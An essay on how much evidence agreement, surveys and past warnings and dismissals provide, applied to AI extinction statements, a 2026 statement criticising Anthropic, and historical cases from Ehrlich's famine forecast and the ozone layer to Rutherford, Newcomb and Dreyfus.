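In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's general principle is false, because agreement can add support even when it isn't independent. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate his objection with people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast. These people may know nothing about the weather, but if they are good judges of meteorologists, their trust is evidence that this one is reliable.

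Suppose Ann is equally likely to be a good source, with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, or a useless one who warns half the time regardless. Her average rates are 70% and 30%, so her warning has a ratio of 2.33. Ben never examines the danger, but he follows 80% of good sources and 20% of useless ones, and repeats whatever they say. The chance that both warn is:

- if the danger is real: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.41
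- if it is not: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

The ratio rises to about 4.6, which supports Coady. But no number of well-informed followers of Ann can raise it above 9, the ratio for a source that the listener knows to be good. If Ben chose whom to follow for their charm or politics, the ratio would stay at 2.33.

The example also satisfies Goldman's formula. Ben joins Ann in 59% of her correct warnings and 30% of her false alarms, because Ann is more likely to be the kind of person he follows when her warning is correct. Coady's objection refutes the slogan that followers never count, but it doesn't refute the proof.

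Coady also grants that Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, which he illustrates with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people see what others decided before them and sensibly go along with it, even against their own evidence. Suppose a danger starts out as likely as not, each person has equally strong private evidence, and the first two both warn. A third person whose evidence is reassuring still has two pieces of evidence for the danger and one against, so she warns too, and so does everyone after her. A listener therefore learns no more from a thousand warnings than from the first two.

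The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing. She distinguishes parrots from followers who check the source's reliability, watch for reasons to doubt it and compare the claim with what they already know. On her view, parrots add nothing because they are irrational, so the principle isn't needed to explain it. Barnett's chicken story is a counterexample to this explanation, since everyone in it is rational and the extra people still add nothing.

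Barnett's test is whether a listener could have predicted the agreement. If Ben checks Ann's warnings but would agree with her whatever he found, his agreement adds no evidence. If he always confirms her correct warnings and catches half of her false alarms, his agreement doubles the likelihood ratio from 4 to 8. If the listener already knows that Ben examined Ann's record and decided to trust her, that decision is evidence, but his later agreement with a particular warning adds nothing.

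Agreement adds evidence only if it is less likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Being unpredictable isn't enough. Barnett gives the example of a student who copies his neighbour's answer unless a die roll comes up six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but anyone who has seen the neighbour's answer learns nothing from his.

People don't reliably make these allowances. *Social influence and informational independence* reports that participants in one earlier experiment gave less weight to sources that were not independent, while participants in another made no distinction.

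### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers in 2023 included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence contains no probability, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside one who puts it at 50%. It also contains no reasons, so a signature doesn't show whether the signer had studied the question or trusted Hinton. The center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. If researchers had become worried independently and kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, the statement made their opinions public. But a letter that makes a worry respectable also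 makes it easier for people to sign because famous people have.

What signers wrote elsewhere is better evidence of separate reasoning. Hinton and Bengio each explained in 2023 why they had become more worried, so a listener can compare their reasons. But both were reacting partly to the same rapid progress in language models, and they could have misread it in the same way.

### Surveys of AI researchers

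A survey avoids some of these problems, because the organisers choose whom to ask, people answer without seeing a list of famous names, and the results include those who aren't worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An open letter could have collected a thousand signatures from this group, and its readers would not have learned that about half the group put the chance below 10%.

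Even respondents who answer privately may have read the same few books and essays, or heard the same dismissals from senior colleagues. The wide spread of their answers shows that they weren't all copying one person, but Barnett's student with the die would produce a spread too. A survey would be better evidence if it asked what each person had read, which facts had changed their mind, and what they had thought before the subject became popular. Researchers who reached similar answers from different evidence would deserve more weight than the same number who cited one essay. About 85% of the researchers contacted didn't respond, and they may have held different views.

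### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

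The variety of signers is the best evidence that they reasoned independently. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that they ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Nate Soares, who warns of human extinction, signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted such warnings, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. Few people would have predicted that these three would agree about AI safety, and probably none of them deferred to the others.

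But separate reasoning adds little evidence if each signer would have signed anyway. Someone who considers every company at the frontier unsafe would sign whether or not Anthropic was unusually careless, and so might someone who dislikes its lobbying for regulation. Suppose such a critic has a 95% chance of signing if the charge is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.06. Ten of these critics, even if fully independent, have a combined ratio of only 1.7, which makes them weaker evidence than one independent source with a ratio of 4.

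Other parts of the list are less varied. Three signers are leaders of the Future of Life Institute, three lead or founded PauseAI organisations, and two work for the campaign group ControlAI. People usually join such groups because they already share a view, though colleagues can disagree. The form has fields for a name, an email address, a title and an affiliation, but none for how the person reached the conclusion. People who signed after the first day could also see who had already signed.

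Publicity can also make a claim seem to have more sources than it does. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the center as joining a "rare coalition", but the contact addresses it lists are the center's own. On the same day, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) made much the same accusation. A reader who saw both pages and then a news story might think three sources had confirmed the charge.

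Readers can check some of the charges without relying on the signatures. Constantin reports that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development, and anyone can compare the company's old and new policies. The signatures matter more for the judgment that such changes make the company unsafe. They are weak evidence about AI catastrophe, because the statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic and Pinker could sign it without believing the warning.

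### Skeptics who cite the same critics

The same arithmetic applies to dismissals. If twenty columnists say language models can't become dangerous, and all rely on Gary Marcus for the technical argument, together they provide about as much evidence on that point as Marcus alone. They add something if they have shown they can tell good technical critics from bad ones, for example by dropping a critic whose forecasts failed. They add nothing if they chose Marcus because he agreed with them, and neither do twenty warners who chose Hinton for that reason.

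For example, Yann LeCun dismissed the alarm over Mythos in response to Aisle's claim about smaller models. A journalist who quotes both LeCun and Aisle on that claim has one piece of technical work and one endorsement of it. LeCun is qualified to spot a bad comparison, so his endorsement could add support, but only if he would have been less willing to give it had the comparison been wrong.

The best-known critics sometimes rely on different arguments. Marcus stresses the technical limits of language models, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. These arguments can fail for different reasons, so together they are stronger evidence than either one repeated. But they support different claims. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows AI to keep improving, so a skeptic who counts both arguments as evidence that AI will stop improving has misread theirs.

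A listener can look for copying by checking whether writers share mistakes. Two writers who both give a correct figure may each have looked it up, but two who give the same wrong figure probably got it from the same place. Signs of independent reasoning include a test the writer ran, an objection the leading critic never raised, or an article dated before the critic's own.

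## How past warnings about technology turned out

People often answer a warning about AI by citing an earlier warning that proved wrong. In "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument", on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander examines a version that spread on Twitter: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. He compares this to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

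### What the coffee argument would need

Alexander tries to find a better argument behind it. People may mean that most technologies do no great harm, but they say the same about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. Or they may mean that predictions of doom always fail. But the forecasts they mock were usually about mass death, which has happened in the Black Death, the Second World War and the AIDS epidemic. Predictions of human extinction have all failed so far, but nobody would be left to record a correct one, so that record would look the same however credible the predictions were.

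On the most promising reading, the coffee story is meant to remind listeners of many other needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander replies that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To draw a conclusion about AI from the needless panics, someone would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this, and that it may be impossible.

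He finds the same weakness in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns about advanced AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This example shows only that such dismissals are sometimes wrong.

The coffee argument would carry weight if most warnings of some kind had proved false, warnings about AI were of that kind, and the speaker had picked the examples without regard to how they turned out. The last condition matters most, because anyone who looks for a failed warning will find one, whether 10% or 90% of warnings fail. A single example found this way therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

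A random sample of past warnings could settle how often such alarms are false, which no number of handpicked stories can do. Suppose one person thinks 80% of alarms are false and another thinks 40% are. One false alarm drawn at random favours the first view by 2 to 1. If eight out of ten random draws were false alarms, they would favour it by about 28 to 1.

Coffee is a poor example of a mistaken warning. Kings and queens complained that coffee houses encouraged revolution, and Alexander points out that people did use them to organise, including before the French Revolution.

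### Two counts of past alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 over threats to public health, according to the *Resources* review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed them in a 1977 book, and Mazur returned to them a generation later, when scientists knew much more. He judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

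Lawless drew up the list before it was clear whether many of the warnings were valid, which is this sample's great advantage. But it includes only warnings that became public controversies, and it has only 31 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in 2001, covered only cases in which people had given early warnings and nobody had acted. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. Most came from a few books and websites by critics of regulation and other researchers, including Mazur.

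Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first at the conclusions of international scientific panels, then at those of national agencies, and then at journal articles. Their case list divides up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
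|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence not settled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
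| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. That may be fair to regulators, but a count of four false alarms out of 88 greatly understates how often warners are wrong. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is missing from the four only because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original paper's twelve authors withdrew their support for its findings, but vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell in the meantime. A track record of the people who raised that alarm should count it as false.

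The share of warnings that proved right depends heavily on how we count the unregulated and unsettled cases. If we compare only the 28 real risks with the four false alarms, the warnings were right 88% of the time. If we also count the 11 unregulated alarms as false, the figure falls to 65%, and if we count the 32 unsettled cases as false too, it falls to 37%. None of these percentages describes warnings in general, because the sample consists of alarms that somebody had already called false. For example, it doesn't include the alarm over the drug thalidomide, which was correct.

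### Who has to prove what

The main published criticism of the count came from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He was responding to an earlier version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or taken a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms.

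Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so others could try. But their rules make it very hard for any alarm to qualify as false. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky put the burden of proof on the warners and reached nearly the opposite result. For *But Is It True?*, he and a group of students with no scientific training read the research behind dozens of health and environmental controversies. They found no case that appeared nearly as serious as environmentalists had claimed, according to *Balance in the Earth*, a review by the historian Alan Brinkley in The New Republic. Brinkley objected that Wildavsky had chosen his cases selectively, leaving out air and water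 pollution, where the dangers were beyond dispute and environmentalists had achieved a great deal.

The two sides can judge a warning differently while disagreeing little about the facts, as they did with acid rain. Wildavsky found no evidence of significant danger except in a few places, such as some high-altitude forests. Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk, citing a US government assessment that found damage to sensitive high-altitude forests. If a warner had said in advance how much forest would die, it would have been harder to defend both verdicts.

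A third count, in *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), looked for past situations similar to the alarm over global warming. It found 26 environmental alarms over two hundred years and classed all of the alarming forecasts as wrong. If 42% of alarms are false, as in Mazur's sample, the chance that 26 alarms picked at random would all be false is less than one in a billion. The two counts must therefore differ in how cases were selected or in what counted as false.

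The economist Julian Simon used a list of this kind to make a forecast. His chapter *Bad Environmental and Resource Scares*, from the mid-1990s, lists "definitely disproven threats" from prehistoric flint shortages onwards. Given that history, Simon guessed that global warming would be "barely worthy of consideration ten years from now". He was making the coffee argument with dozens of examples, and his forecast was still wrong. One reason is that the list had errors that favoured his conclusion. It counted as disproven the finding that lead lowers children's intelligence, which scientists now accept. Another reason is that even an accurate list of false alarms can't show what share of all alarms are false.

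### Panics over new media

Fears about children's entertainment have recurred especially regularly. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children and reported in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Critics later made similar claims about comic books, television, video games and social media.

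Orben divides the cycle into four stages. A new medium spreads and parents become alarmed, often because they connect it with another social change, such as a rise in juvenile crime. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start again with the same crude question of whether the new medium harms all children. Before they reach a useful answer, another medium arrives and the public moves on.

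Orben's account doesn't support counting each past warning as a false alarm. In her telling, evidence never calmed the public, and people moved their worries to the next technology. Nobody refuted the fear of radio in a way that people accepted. The best evidence against such fears came from a major study of television, which found no increase in aggression, but a US task force still concluded that violent programmes contributed to violence in society.

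Orben's history shows that the public reacts to new media with alarm almost automatically, like someone who warns about everything. That alarm is therefore very weak evidence that social media harms teenagers, but its resemblance to the fear of radio is no evidence that social media is safe.

How well Orben's pattern fits worries about AI depends on who is worried. It fits ordinary public unease about chatbots fairly well. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argues that it doesn't explain warnings from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The commenter suggests that these researchers are more like the Manhattan Project scientists who feared that nuclear weapons might lead to human extinction.

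### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, an accomplished population biologist at Stanford, issued one of the most famous failed warnings of the last century in *The Population Bomb* (1968). According to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*, his wife Anne co-wrote the book without credit, and it sold three million copies. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reprints part of the prologue, which forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

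Famine became much rarer after the 1960s, although Ehrlich had predicted a death toll several times that decade's. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) gives Our World in Data figures for famines that killed more than 100,000 people each. These famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s, when the world's population was about three billion, and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when it was more than twice as large.

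Ehrlich's defenders make two arguments. Population Connection, a group that campaigns on population growth, reports that he meant his warnings to prevent disaster, and that he blamed his mistakes about agriculture on the Green Revolution, the unforeseeable rise in crop yields. But he forecast famine in spite of any crash programme, so his defenders can't argue that people prevented it by listening and acting in time. The Green Revolution explains why the forecast failed, but it doesn't justify his claim that famine was certain, which he had no grounds to make if nobody could foresee crop yields.

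Usefully, and unlike most warnings about AI, the forecast gave a period and a rough number of deaths, so everyone could see by 1980 that it was wrong. It is more troubling that *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) suggested that the original book's basic message was "even more important today than it was forty years ago". The Ehrlichs could consistently keep that message because it was broader than the famine forecast. But if mass famine in the 1970s would have strengthened the case for it, the absence of mass famine had to weaken the case at least a little.

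False warnings can also do harm when people believe them. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* credits Ehrlich with alerting the public to environmental decline, but adds that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Anyone weighing the consequences of a false alarm should include this kind of harm as well as wasted money.

Paul Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026 (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). People will probably keep citing him as a reason to doubt warnings about AI. His record is a good reason to discount his later forecasts and those of anyone who relied on his methods, but it is very little evidence about a warning that other people base on other facts.

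### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Limiting emissions prevented much greater ozone losses.

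Someone who looked only at that outcome might group the warning with Ehrlich's. Simon listed the ozone hole among disproven threats, arguing that nobody had found a connection between thinner ozone and skin cancer. Wildavsky was more cautious. He agreed that letting CFC emissions grow unchecked was "clearly unwise", though he expected little or no harm from ozone loss.

We can tell that the warning about CFCs had substance without guessing what would have happened if there had been no treaty. Molina and Rowland described a chemical process that other scientists could look for in the atmosphere, and the damage began before governments acted. As Mazur notes in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, there is now broad agreement that CFCs destroy stratospheric ozone. It is harder to say how many cases of skin cancer the treaty prevented, because that depends on a model of a world in which emissions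 continued.

### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. Organisations spent heavily in the late 1990s to find and repair them, and January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures. Bayesian Investor (2018), in a post about a book on warnings, cites this episode and the population bomb as examples of failed warnings.

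But people made at least two claims about the bug. One was that programs would fail if nobody repaired them. The other, which some people still defended in late 1999, was that repairs were inadequate or even impossible, so disaster would come regardless. The quiet New Year refuted the second claim as plainly as the 1970s refuted Ehrlich. It had much less bearing on the first, because so many programs had been repaired by then.

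Testing the first claim requires looking at organisations that did little. One of Alexander's readers recalls expecting serious damage because roughly half of small businesses, accounting for about a quarter of the economy, had done nothing about the bug. The damage didn't come, and the reader still doesn't know why. Critics of the spending make a similar point about countries such as Italy, which prepared late and also had few serious failures.

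These comparisons suggest that at least some of the repairs were unnecessary, but another reader suggests that small businesses mostly used standard software, which its makers had fixed. A shop owner who installed an ordinary update would have been protected without ever thinking about the year 2000. Both readers were offering recollections and guesses, so an investigator would still need to check their claims.

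A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that, if the bug was dangerous, each unrepaired business had a 10% chance of a serious failure. If 100 businesses did nothing, the chance that none would fail was about 1 in 38,000, so a complete lack of failures would be overwhelming evidence against the danger. But if software makers had quietly protected 95 of them, only five were unrepaired. The chance that none of those five would fail was 59%, so the lack of failures would be hardly any evidence.

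### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

When people act on a warning, the absence of harm is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, a 95% chance of causing visible harm. If everyone ignores the warning and no harm appears, the probability that the danger was real falls to about 5%. If people instead take precautions that reduce the chance of visible harm from a real danger to 20%, and no harm appears, the probability falls only to about 44%.

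A scorer who counts prevented disasters as false alarms will underrate the most persuasive warners the most. Suppose a warner raised 25 alarms, 20 of them about real dangers, and people acted on ten of those 20 in time to prevent any harm. The scorer will count ten disasters and 15 false alarms, so the warner will appear to have been right 40% of the time instead of 80%.

But anyone can claim that a warning prevented a disaster, even if the danger was never real. The claim is credible only if there is some evidence of what would have happened without the warning. The 1976 swine flu alarm, one of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accept, shows what that evidence can look like.

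In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. They had a new strain of influenza similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and they knew that earlier vaccination campaigns had started too late. They voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to pay for it.

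The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign reached only 40 million of about 200 million Americans. The government suspended it that December after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

Vaccination doesn't explain why there was no epidemic, because about 160 million Americans went unvaccinated and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The unvaccinated served as a comparison group, and they had no hidden protection on the scale that the small businesses did. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. They do fault the process, because one adviser's suggestion to stockpile the vaccine and wait for a clearer sign was never properly considered.

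Researchers recognized other false alarms when they better understood the mechanism. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the US government required a warning label. Researchers later concluded that the process that causes the cancer in rats appears to be irrelevant in humans. This evidence did not depend on how consumers had responded to the label.

The Southern corn leaf blight is harder to classify. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected the disease to return and destroy much of the maize harvest, so it had farmers plant more. The blight did return but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The forecast was right about the event but wrong about its severity, a distinction that a simple yes-or-no score leaves out. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on tornado warnings, argues that the usual statistics misrepresent the number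 of false alarms.

When there is no untreated group for comparison, investigators can sometimes test an unrepaired copy. An engineer could set the clock forward on an old program and see whether it failed. AI companies can similarly keep a copy of a model that behaved dangerously in tests, along with the results, before they correct it. If the corrected model then causes no harm, outsiders will have some way to tell whether the correction prevented an accident or there was never any danger.

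### Half of a table

Mazur's count fills only the top row of the two-by-two table that meteorologists used for Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts.

| | Real danger | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody raised a public alarm | 18 | 13 |
| Nobody raised a public alarm | Unknown | Unknown |

The top row shows that 58% of alarms were correct, which gives posterior odds of 18 to 13. The likelihood ratio is those odds divided by the prior odds that a new product or technology is dangerous, but the count doesn't include those prior odds. If 5% of new products and technologies are dangerous, the ratio is about 26. If 20% are, it is about 5.5, and if half are, it is about 1.4.

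The bottom row is empty for a different reason in each column. Historians could find some dangers that nobody warned about in time, although a determined search will often turn up somebody who voiced a doubt. The dangers in the 2001 *Late Lessons* volume don't belong in that row, because regulators neglected them despite early warnings, and they count as hits for the warners. Harmless things that nobody feared, such as the ballpoint pen, are so numerous and so little recorded that we can't agree on what to count, so thirteen false alarms could be a quarter of all harmless cases or a tiny fraction.

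Mazur's 18 valid alarms and 13 false ones are enough to compare one kind of alarm with another. The likelihood ratio for any feature of an early warning is its frequency among the valid alarms divided by its frequency among the false ones. Mazur found that warnings that journalists or their sources had worked unusually hard to publicise were no more or less likely to be valid than others, so hype had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Alarms were more often valid when they began with a report of normal research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often valid when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other health scares.

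These are tendencies in a small sample, and Resources points to a major exception. Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer rather than as a researcher at an institution, and while other chemical scares were fresh in the public's mind. Warnings about AI catastrophe have mixed features. Many come from scientists at recognised institutions, but they come alongside many other alarms about AI. They also concern systems that nobody has built yet, so the evidence is much less direct than a laboratory report that a chemical causes tumours in rats.

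## How past dismissals of technology and its dangers turned out

Some dismissals deny that a technology will work, and others deny that it will do harm. Building the technology disproves the first kind, but the second can stay in dispute for decades. Believing that a technology is impossible also gives people a reason to dismiss its dangers. Someone who believed in 1933 that atoms could never supply power, for example, had no reason to fear an atomic bomb.

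### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester on September 11, 1933 that anyone who looked to atoms for power was "talking moonshine". According to Physics World, Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while waiting at a London traffic light. Twelve years after the speech, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

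Rutherford's claim seems to have been narrower than in Stuart Russell's version, where he declares chain reactions impossible. According to the report in The Times, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, Rutherford was discussing what happens when an accelerator fires protons at atoms. He granted that a collision might release more energy than the proton supplied, but said that "on the average" the method would not yield energy.

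A lithium nucleus that absorbs a proton releases about 17 million electronvolts, and the proton might carry only half a million, but nearly all the protons miss. If one in 100 million hits, the accelerator uses 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million released. Europhysics News (2011) also concludes that Rutherford was right about single reactions. A chain reaction avoids this problem because each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, so the accelerator doesn't have to supply every projectile.

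Rutherford's argument therefore applied to only one method of splitting atoms, although his remark about moonshine seemed to dismiss every method. A careful listener could have accepted the argument and still asked whether there was another way.

According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the idea to delay a terrible weapon. If so, he would have said "moonshine" whether or not he thought atomic power was feasible, so his public verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1. But this is a guess about his motive, and his argument about protons was sound regardless.

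### Newcomb's flying machine

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave his reasons at much greater length. His essay "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" appeared in a magazine on October 22, 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Newcomb (1906) included a version in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. There he wrote that the case against building a practical flying machine from known materials and forces was as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be.

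His main argument was that flying machines have more trouble lifting their own weight as they get larger. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. A machine small enough to fit in a watch case might carry a button around a room, but if it were enlarged enough, it could no longer lift even itself.

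This law holds only for machines of the same design, as Newcomb himself said. It shows that larger copies perform worse, but his argument also required that they fail before they are large enough to carry a person. Whether they do depends on how much a good wing lifts and how much an engine weighs. The one relevant figure he gave weakened his case, because he thought a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second.

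Newcomb objected that nobody could land safely at the speed he thought an aeroplane would need. But lift increases with wing area and with the square of speed, so a wing five times as large gives the same lift at less than half the speed. The Wrights' aeroplane had about 510 square feet of wing and flew at roughly 30 miles an hour. Newcomb had also thought success might require a material a hundred times as strong as steel, but the Wrights used wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine.

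Newcomb pointed out that his law works in reverse for airships, which float, and he recommended that engineers study one at least 200 feet in diameter. Large airships did later carry passengers, though aeroplanes replaced them. So a skeptic can give specific reasons, distinguish between proposals and still be wrong about the most important one.

He also relied on the rule that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some agency that nobody had conceived of. This rule would count against almost any old ambition. In 1782 it would have counted against the balloon, which the Montgolfier brothers launched a year later with cloth, paper and fire. Such a rule can help set the prior odds for difficult inventions in general, but it can't be used to identify which ones will work.

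### Dreyfus and early AI

In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He thought the field kept going from early success on simple tasks to bold claims and then to unexpected difficulty.

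Dreyfus expected this difficulty because the programs of the time followed explicit rules, while people rely on abilities that are hard to write down as rules. A chess player notices the promising part of the board without checking every move, and a listener uses context to understand an ambiguous sentence. He argued that a program without these abilities would have to search through too many possibilities as tasks became more realistic.

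Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed Dreyfus's paper in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They regarded him as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, which made them more impressed that he was often right, and for the right reasons. For example, he described the trouble that computers would have with ambiguity. But they thought he went too far when he suggested that AI might be near its limits.

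Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion by 1968, since none was close by then. But a chess program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue won largely by searching about 200 million positions a second, the kind of brute-force search that Dreyfus had expected to fail.

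Neural networks learn from examples, so programmers don't have to write the rules. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart viewed them more favourably than rule-based programs, though both still doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Today's language models are neural networks and handle ambiguous sentences well, so Dreyfus's argument against explicit rules is little reason to doubt them.

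| Skeptic | What the argument covered | Broader conclusion | What got round the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford | Firing protons at atoms | No useful power from atoms | Neutron chain reactions |
| Newcomb | Enlarging a single design | No practical flying machine from known materials | A large, slow wing and a light engine |
| Dreyfus | Programs that follow explicit rules | AI may be near its limits | Much faster search, and networks that learn from examples |

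The arguments in the second column held up much better than the conclusions in the third. A discriminating skeptic names the method that will fail, explains why, and says what kind of method would avoid the objection. A listener can test the explanation by checking whether it would also have ruled out something that already works. If so, the explanation is no evidence against the new proposal.

### The scientists in Merchants of Doubt

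In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a few American physicists who disputed the evidence for one danger after another. Fred Singer did so for acid rain, ozone depletion, second-hand smoke and climate change. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and later disputed the evidence on climate change. He founded the George C. Marshall Institute with William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, and it became a leading source of doubt about global warming.

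In September 1995 Singer told a congressional hearing that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion. Weeks later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who had warned about CFCs in 1974, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on it.

Someone who dismisses every real danger gives no reassurance by dismissing a new warning. A source that dismisses 90% of real dangers and 95% of harmless cases gives very little reassurance, because its dismissal would lower the probability of danger only from, say, 5% to 4.7%.

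Four mistaken dismissals don't establish those rates, though. Oreskes and Conway chose controversies in which the doubters were wrong, so their book can't show how often the same scientists accepted a real danger or correctly rejected a false alarm. It also covers several people, who didn't all dispute every subject, though Singer came closest to doing so.

These scientists also warned about Soviet military power. Seitz, Nierenberg and Jastrow set up their institute to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. Oreskes and Conway attribute this pattern to the scientists' anti-communism and belief in free markets, which made them hostile to environmental regulation. If that is right, the scientists' judgement of a danger depended on the remedy it called for. They could then have been good at telling real military threats from false ones, while their views on pollution gave almost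 no information about whether it was dangerous.

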